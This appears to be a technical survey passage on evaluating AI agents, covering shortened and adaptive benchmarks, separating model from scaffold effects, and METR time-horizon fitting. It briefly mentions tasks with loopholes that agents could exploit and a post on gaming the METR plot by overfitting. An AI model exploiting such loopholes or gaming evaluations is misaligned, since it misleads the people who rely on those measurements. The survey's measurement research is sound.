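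Ndzomga recommends measuring the pass rates by running the first five to ten agents on every task, or closer to 15 for stable results. Adaptive selection may shorten agent tests further. In Bulut's data on coding agents, abilities estimated from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.98 with those from the full benchmark.

### When a new agent is stronger than the earlier ones

All of these methods learn from agents that have already taken the full benchmark, but the most interesting new agent is often better than any of those agents. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per model. Most methods clearly beat the plain average of a random sample when the new models resembled the old ones, but most no longer did when the new models were stronger.

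One exception was a method that corrects the sample average instead of replacing it. It uses the old models' results to predict the new model's result on every item, then checks whether the sampled items look easier than the rest. Suppose a model gets 60% of the sample right, and the predictions average 58% for the sample and 53% for the other items. The method lowers the estimate by almost 5 points, to about 55%. Even if the predictions are poor, the estimate stays roughly right because it starts from the sample average. The method beat the plain average even for stronger models, but its advantage was modest and shrank as the models improved.

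Adaptive tests have a related problem with items that every earlier model failed. These items all receive about the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, so the test has no basis for choosing among them, and a strong new model soon reaches them. If the model's ability is three units above the hardest items, 25 items with a = 1 give a standard error of 0.94, compared with 0.4 when the items' difficulty matches the model's ability.

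The usual response is to update the item parameters with results from newer models, as both Hofmann and colleagues and Polo and colleagues recommend. Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability, and choosing new tasks if the short test's rank correlation with the full benchmark falls below 0.75. An evaluator who follows this advice still has to run the full benchmark on the agents that attract the most attention.

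### How well random items do

Random selection is a strong baseline. When new models resembled the old ones, Zhang and colleagues found that using regression to predict the full score from a random sample reduced the average error by 37% compared with using the sample's plain average. The combined estimate from tinyBenchmarks reduced it by 30%. Searching 10,000 random samples for the best one raised the reduction only to 42%, so learning to predict the full score mattered more than choosing the items.

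Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared ways of shortening 70 benchmarks to between 2% and 50% of their items. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average error was 3.47 points for random items and 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks. On ten agent benchmarks, the errors were 6.14 and 6.27. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) tested a method that removes items that are too similar, and also found that random samples of the same size estimated accuracy better at nearly every level of shortening.

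The information formula helps explain this. Suppose a benchmark's items all have a = 1 and their difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3. For an agent with θ = 0, about 41 random items give as much information as 25 perfectly placed ones. For an agent with θ = 3, at the edge of the range, about 75 random items are needed. Careful selection therefore helps most with very weak and very strong agents. Its advantage is smaller for agents in the middle of the range, and poor estimates of the item parameters can easily erase it.

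Random sampling has a different weakness, which is that it occasionally produces a very misleading sample. Language models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so a sample that happens to be easy is easy for nearly all of them. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models doesn't average this error away. The error does less harm to rankings, because it moves most scores in the same direction. But on small agent benchmarks, a random sample can also rank models badly. On Online Mind2Web, the worst random selection in Ndzomga's study had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the full benchmark.

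Ling and colleagues' remedy, BestRand, runs a few cheap models on a large pool of items, draws many random subsets of the pool, and keeps the subset on which these models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. BestRand reduced the average error from 3.47 to 2.92 points on the text benchmarks and from 6.14 to 5.43 on the agent benchmarks. It is simpler than an IRT-based test for an evaluator who only wants to estimate the full score. The case for IRT is stronger when the aim is to follow one model's ability over a wide range.

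### Overused items

An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so an adaptive test keeps choosing the items with the highest estimated discriminations. Some of those estimates are high by luck, as the split-half check on AdvBench showed. If an item's true discrimination is half its estimate, it gives only a quarter of the expected information at even odds. A test made entirely of such items would have twice the standard error that the evaluator calculates.

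Frequent use also makes items easier to leak or memorise. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) measured how often an adaptive test reused items on five benchmarks. The average item appeared in fewer than 12% of the models' tests, and two models typically shared 13–24% of their items, whereas models that take a fixed short test share all of them. Shorter adaptive tests relied more on the same few informative items.

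Kipnis and colleagues made a second version of metabench with entirely different items, then trained three small language models on the first version. The models' scores rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points on the first version and by 0.4 to 3.3 points on the second. An evaluator who keeps a second version private can use a gap like this to detect memorisation.

### Less detail about separate skills

A short test can estimate the overall score well but measure individual skills poorly. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 100-item version averages fewer than two items per subject. Even if a model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly and the items have a discrimination of a = 1, two items give a standard error of 1.4 for the model's ability in a subject, which is too large to separate most models.

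Adaptive selection can make the coverage worse. Hofmann and colleagues fit one ability per benchmark, so items that test an unusual skill, like the translation tasks in the earlier example, tend to get low discriminations and are rarely selected. Ndzomga's rule discards tasks that fewer than 30% of agents have solved, including any that would show that a new agent can do something earlier agents couldn't.

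Zhuang and colleagues propose cognitive diagnosis models, which link each item to the skills it requires and estimate every skill separately. One skill often depends on another, as algebra does on arithmetic, and the models can use this to reduce the number of items needed. However, someone first has to label each item with the right skills, and the dependencies found in people may not hold for AI systems. A simpler solution is to give a separate short test for each skill that matters. For MMLU's 57 subjects, 25 items each would total 1,425, about a tenth of the benchmark, provided each subject has enough items of the right difficulty.

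## Separating the language model from its scaffold

A leaderboard success rate measures a language model and its scaffold together, so it can't show how much each contributed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) cites an example from the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another. If a different model had scored 55% in a third scaffold, these numbers wouldn't show which model was better.

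A company that plans to use one particular agent can ignore the problem because it only needs that agent's score. Someone choosing a model for their own scaffold, or tracking the progress of models, needs to know how much a score would change with a different scaffold.

### Adding two abilities

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split the ability in the Rasch formula into two parts:

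P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ + θₛ − b)))

Here θₘ is the language model's ability, θₛ is the scaffold's and b is the task's difficulty. A model with θₘ = 1 has a 62% chance of succeeding at a task with b = 1 in a scaffold with θₛ = 0.5, and a 38% chance in one with θₛ = −0.5. The formula implies that a scaffold that is better than another for one model is better for every model by the same amount on the ability scale.

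The formula for separating a model's contribution from its scaffold's has been applied to four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, in which agents make programs run faster. The same agent rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does, and this overlap connects the benchmarks. The formula can also predict how an untested pairing of model and scaffold will perform, as long as each appears elsewhere in the data.

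Ge and colleagues tested such predictions on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In their data for the other two benchmarks, every model ran in the same scaffold. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Prediction for unseen combinations | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
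|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Rasch fit that included the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The predictions are good, but they are a weak test of whether the two abilities add. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, the AUC for hidden results on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. Using the smaller did equally well. Much of the AUC comes from identifying which tasks are hard, so several formulas will do well if they get an agent's general level roughly right.

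The separate ability estimates for scaffolds are less certain than the predictions. Of the 72 scaffolds in the four-benchmark fit, 46 appeared only once, and those paired with a strong model tended to get high ability estimates. Ge and colleagues also warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being additive as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

### Scaffold orderings that reverse

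In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched the public results of SWE-bench Verified for evidence against a fixed scaffold effect. Only 61 of the 134 submissions named a single language model in a usable form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points across the leaderboard's top thirty entries.

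They then compared pairs of scaffolds that had each run the same two models. In six of nine comparisons, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly from one model to the other. This doesn't necessarily contradict the additive formula, because they measured the gap in tasks solved rather than in ability. A scaffold that adds one unit of ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but an 88% chance only to 95%.

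A reversal in which scaffold does better is stronger evidence against the additive formula, because under that formula the better scaffold is the same for every model. Liu and colleagues found two reversals, both involving a scaffold from the software company EPAM. With GPT-4o, EPAM's scaffold solved 26% of the tasks, while Agentless and AutoCodeRover solved 38–39%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved more than either.

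The comparison with Agentless doesn't settle which scaffold is better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agentless led EPAM by about 12 or 13 points with GPT-4o, and the gap shifted by 15.1 points in EPAM's favor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so EPAM's lead with that model must have been only 2 or 3 points. EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so another submission could easily have reversed the order. The significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between submissions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

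An additive formula fitted to the percentage scores explained 98.9% of the variance. But the formula has 16 free parameters and the data covered only 20 combinations of model and scaffold, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

### Shares for the model, the scaffold and the pair

Bulut estimates how far ability departs from a simple sum. The formula gives each run, meaning one agent's results on a whole benchmark, an ability with three parts:

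θ = μ + γ + δ

Bulut writes θ as the sum of a model effect μ, a scaffold effect γ, and a pair effect δ, which is whatever the other two don't explain. The Rasch formula then uses θ to give the chance of success. Setting δ to zero for every run gives the additive formula of Ge and colleagues. Bulut assumes that each effect follows a normal distribution with its own variance, so each effect's share of the variance in θ is its variance divided by the sum of the three variances.

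The data were 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, with one result per task, and 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, most with five attempts per task. Bulut also fitted the formula to a "connected core" of each benchmark's runs. To find it, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared with only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until none remained to remove.

| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
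|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals from a parametric bootstrap, in which Bulut simulated 100 data sets from the fitted formula and refitted the formula to each one. In the SWE-bench core, which has ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's share could be from negligible to more than a third.

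### Why the two partitions differ

Of the 111 models in the full SWE-bench data, 93 appear in only one scaffold. This count treats each undisclosed model and each mixture of models as its own model. Of the 65 scaffolds, 39 ran with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the data can't separate their effects.

Suppose such a run has an ability two units above the average. The results determine only the sum, μ + γ + δ = 2, so μ = 2 with γ = 0 fits exactly as well as μ = 0 with γ = 2. The assumed normal distributions determine the split by dividing the total in proportion to the three variances. With Bulut's variance estimates for all runs, the model is assigned 1.06, the scaffold 0.76 and the pair 0.18. Testing the same agent on more tasks would measure the total more precisely but would not improve the split.

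Confounding is Bulut's explanation for the untrustworthy 38%, but the estimated variances point to a second reason for the difference between the two partitions.

| Variance | All runs | Connected core |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.66 | 5.11 |
| Scaffold | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| Pair | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Total | 3.14 | 6.27 |

The scaffold variance is only somewhat lower in the core than on the whole leaderboard, while the model variance is three times as high. Confounding affects how the total variance is divided but is unlikely to explain why it doubled. The ten models in the core apparently differ more in ability than those on the whole leaderboard. If their variance had been 1.66, the scaffold's share in the core would have been 30% instead of 14%.

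Scaffolds can also have a large effect while accounting for a small share of the variance. The scaffold variance of 0.85 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92, and a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises a 50% chance of success to 72%. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives 62%. The choice of scaffold can therefore determine which of two models of similar ability scores higher, even though models account for most of the variance across a leaderboard.

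### Additivity fails the test but predicts well

Bulut tested additivity by removing δ and measuring how much worse the formula fitted. The test statistic was 228 for all SWE-bench runs, 185 for the SWE-bench core and 181 for the Terminal-Bench core. Values above 3.8 are significant at the 5% level, so ability is clearly not an exact sum of the two effects in these data.

It is less clear that particular models and scaffolds suit each other, because the pair effect also absorbs differences in scaffold version and number of attempts allowed, as well as luck that affects a whole run. With 500 tasks, the typical standard error of a run's ability is only 0.14, so the test can detect quite small variation from any of these sources. It also picks up bad data: including two runs whose task files contradicted their reported scores would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

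Bulut then predicted the success rates of runs left out of the fit. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What the remaining runs included | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the scaffold | 7.4 (36) | 4.1 (102) |
| Only one of them | 11.2 (83) | 10.9 (31) |
| Neither | 11.7 (23) | 19.6 (8) |

The 36 SWE-bench runs in the first row each used a combination that no other run had used. Another 24 runs shared their combination with at least one other run, and the error for them was 4.6 points. But the 95% intervals for those 24 runs' abilities contained the full-benchmark value only 58% of the time, so runs with the same labels differ by more than measurement error.

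An error of 4 to 7 points is small compared with the range of the leaderboards, but most of the accuracy comes from knowing which model was used. Averaging the same model's other runs gave errors of 7.2 points for the first group on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Including the scaffold in the prediction therefore didn't help on SWE-bench Verified and reduced the error by less than a point on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

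The model effects seem fairly reliable when models run in several scaffolds. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut refitted the formula without those runs, and the resulting model effects had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2, across 25 models. Ge and colleagues had found 0.974 in a similar comparison, but their fit included the Terminus 2 results, so some agreement was automatic.

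In the SWE-bench core, the order of two models reversed between scaffolds in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps between the models. This is compatible with the reversals that Liu and colleagues found in the order of scaffolds. Scaffolds differ less than models do, so an effect specific to one model-scaffold pair can change the order of scaffolds more easily than an effect of the same size can change the order of models.

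None of these estimates is causal. Developers choose a model and scaffold together and tune one to the other, so a scaffold's estimated effect may be high partly because the team using it put in more work.

### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Experimenters can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's by running every model in every scaffold. Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. One model's success rates differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, so the choice of scaffold affected token use far more than success.

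Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models and three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question, and found larger effects. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On its second difficulty level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the worst scaffold and 84% in the best. This 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers, and counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. The worst scaffold also had different tools, so the gap isn't due only to how the scaffolds organised the work.

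Starace expected scaffolds to matter less for more capable models. The effects varied significantly by model, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a better scaffold. Evaluators therefore can't assume scaffold effects will disappear as models improve.

None of these experiments shows whether changing the scaffold alters more results than rerunning the same agent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) made that comparison with seven models in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. Changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as an identical rerun, while changing the model altered 26%.

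No scaffold was consistently best. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on a set of 445 tasks. This may be partly because OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit, whereas Claude Code asks the model to go on. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on a set of 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 points on the larger set.

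*ANCHOR* (2026) reports an even larger reversal on a different coding benchmark. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in the Cline scaffold, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode. These comparisons were not tested for significance, but they show that the pair effect can be much larger than one would expect from Bulut's averages.

### Designing an evaluation that can separate them

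To compare models, an evaluator should run them all in one reference scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent or Terminus 2, so that differences between scaffolds don't affect the ranking. Each result still depends partly on how well the model works with that particular scaffold, and a model trained for another scaffold may do worse than it could. The evaluator also can't measure scaffold effects from results in a single scaffold.

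Running the same models in several scaffolds addresses both problems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* derives the highest reliability that a ranking of models can reach with unlimited tasks:

R = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₚ/n)

The squared correlation between measured and true model effects (R) depends on the variance between models (Vₘ), the variance specific to model-scaffold pairs (Vₚ), and the number of scaffolds in which each model runs (n). With Bulut's estimates for the SWE-bench core, Vₘ = 5.11 and Vₚ = 0.31, one scaffold gives R = 0.94. For closely matched models with Vₘ = 0.2 and the same Vₚ, one scaffold gives R = 0.39 and four give 0.72.

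Real leaderboards show the same limit. On nine agent benchmarks, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking whole agents but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models inside them. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Once a benchmark has a reasonable number of tasks, an evaluator with money for more runs should usually spend it on more scaffolds.

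The evaluator doesn't need to test every combination. With 20 models and 10 scaffolds, testing them all takes 200 runs. Running all 20 models in the reference scaffold, and three of them in each of the other nine, takes 47. Those 47 runs are enough to estimate both main effects if the three shared models are typical, but they can't show whether any of the other 17 models does unusually well or badly in a particular one of those nine scaffolds. Anyone who intends to deploy a model should therefore also test it in the scaffold they will use.

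Repeated runs are necessary to tell a real effect of a model-scaffold pairing from luck. In Liu and Han's first run on the 445-task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have suggested a scaffold effect on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

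Repeating whole runs also shows how much of δ is specific to the pair of model and scaffold. Suppose the variance of δ is 0.31, and the difference between two identical runs has a variance of 0.20 after allowing for measurement error. Each run contributes half of that, so 0.10 of the variance in δ is variation from run to run and the remaining 0.21 is specific to the pair. Repeated runs also reveal failures that a single run can miss. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of its combinations of agent settings and task finished in some runs but not in others.

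For this calculation to work, the evaluator must keep everything else the same and record it, including the scaffold's version, its time and length limits, and how it connects to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Without that record, a reader would mistake the 54-point difference for a difference in ability.

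## Fitting success curves against human working time

The abilities in the previous sections have no natural unit, and they shift when the group of agents changes. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, reports ability in minutes and hours instead. Its measure, the time horizon, is the human working time of tasks on which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people need for it, and reads the horizon off the agent curve (success against difficulty). The two hours in a two-hour horizon are human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

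### Collecting the human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combined three task suites to cover durations from one second to 30 hours.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file that probably contains a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between formats |
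| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model with scrambled inputs |

METR staff timed themselves on the SWAA tasks. For the other two suites, METR timed paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 HCAST tasks, researchers had to estimate the time.

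A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the human time is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because times for the same task are roughly log-normal, and because it predicted the agents' success better. For RE-Bench, people instead worked for a fixed eight hours, and their average score became the threshold for success.

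Leaving out failed attempts is debatable. Many people failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up early, which the payment scheme encouraged. But a person who would have needed ten hours is more likely to give up than one who needs four, so the successful times probably understate how long tasks take. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

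### From results to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve to that agent's results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope of the agent's success curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. With logarithms to base 2, β is the change in the log-odds of success each time t doubles.

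Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.30), or 77%. On a four-hour task, two doublings above the horizon, the chance is 23%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 60/2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

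Some tasks are close variants of each other, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and agents tend to get similar results on them. Kwa and colleagues group these tasks into families and weight each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The uncertainty intervals come from a bootstrap with three levels:

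1. Draw task families at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw tasks at random within each chosen family.
3. Draw attempts at random within each chosen task.
4. Refit the curve, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons and shows how much the estimate could change with a different sample of similar tasks. An unusually easy sample would raise every agent's horizon, so the errors in different agents' horizons are correlated. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon.

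A model with a 50% chance of success at its horizon can still succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

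### Differences from item response theory

In METR's formula, log h replaces ability θ and log t replaces difficulty b. IRT estimates b from the agents' results, while METR measures t by timing people. METR can therefore fit each agent separately, and adding a stronger agent doesn't change the horizons of older ones.

The slope also belongs to the agent in METR's formula, rather than to the item as in the 2PL, so two agents' curves can cross. An agent with a 50-minute horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, so it is more reliable on short tasks than the agent in the example above, even though its 50% horizon is shorter.

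METR's approach depends on human time predicting how hard a task is for agents. It did so fairly well in the original data, where a regression on the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates. There are clear exceptions outside the suite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people but hard for AI systems, and tasks that take people extremely long but AI systems very little time.

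Timing people is also slow and expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating task difficulty from agents' results and calibrating it to known human times, so that evaluators can predict human times for tasks in a new benchmark. However, the difficulty estimates would again depend on which agents took part.

### Doubling times and the 2026 revision

In the first results, horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate.

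It was less clear whether growth had sped up. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put growth since 2023 within 11% of the long-run rate. The revised version put it about 20% above that rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original suite with a larger one. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that agents could exploit.

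| | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure for the revised suite reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it couldn't change much. The recent trend steepened because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If so, part of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks rather than from better agents.

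METR also moved to different evaluation software, which changed the scaffold. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Both GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. A time horizon therefore describes a language model in a particular scaffold, as do the abilities in the previous section.

Agents soon outgrew the revised suite as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

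METR's newest results appeared on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

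A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two recent figures for the revised suite, so growth has not slowed noticeably. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around mid-2029 on the long-run trend, or most likely by the end of 2027 on the faster one. Going from a 40-hour week to a month would take about two doublings, or seven to eight months at the current rate, which agrees with the faster forecast.

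### Why the intervals widen

An evaluator can locate the 50% point well only if the suite has tasks on both sides of it. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't reach 50% within the data. The evaluator then has to extrapolate, and small differences in the results produce large differences in the estimated horizon.

If the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and the slope is known to be 0.6 per doubling, the horizon is 16 × 2^(L/0.6) hours, where L is the log-odds of success on these tasks.

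| Successes on the 20 tasks | Estimated horizon | With one more success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| 16 | 79 hours | 119 hours |
| 18 | 203 hours | 480 hours |
| 19 | 480 hours | No finite estimate |

One extra success adds four hours to the first agent's horizon and 277 hours to the third agent's. The slope is also uncertain in practice. With 16 successes, a slope of 0.4 would give a horizon of 177 hours instead of 79.

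The published estimates follow this pattern. The first four rows below are the January 2026 estimates, and the last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Language model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 |
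| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

Adding suitable tasks narrows the intervals. With the original suite, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) insists that readers take such intervals seriously. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the human times for those tasks are guesses.

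A few tasks can therefore substantially change a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, warns that a developer could raise a model's horizon by solving a few of the long RE-Bench tasks, whether by luck or by overfitting. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 at most 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised solutions, so the successes appear genuine.

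### Other curve shapes

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and each failure counts heavily against a steep curve. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of success and it fails, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9. These penalties make the whole fitted curve flatter, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon.

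METR demonstrated the problem by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The drop violates one of Chojecki's axioms for test batteries, that a score should not fall when an agent improves.

An error in METR's code had a similar effect until March 2026. The fit included a penalty on large slopes, which made all the curves too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

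METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results fell within the published intervals. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent gave the best predictions on task families that METR had left out of the fit, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than information.

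*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* suggests another shape for the curve, exponential decay. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would then succeed on 84% of 15-minute tasks and have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The 80% horizon would always be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. METR also tried a more flexible version that lets the chance of failure change over time, and it predicted tasks left out of the fit about as well as the ordinary logistic curve.

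### A re-analysis with item response theory

All these curves treat human time as the measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption with METR's data for 26 language models on 228 tasks. They replaced log t with a flexible curve f:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's with a shared slope. The fuller version is an IRT model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty.

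The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI systems, whatever their length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spent on instructions may partly explain the flat stretch. In a sample of recordings, Kwa and colleagues found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25–75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

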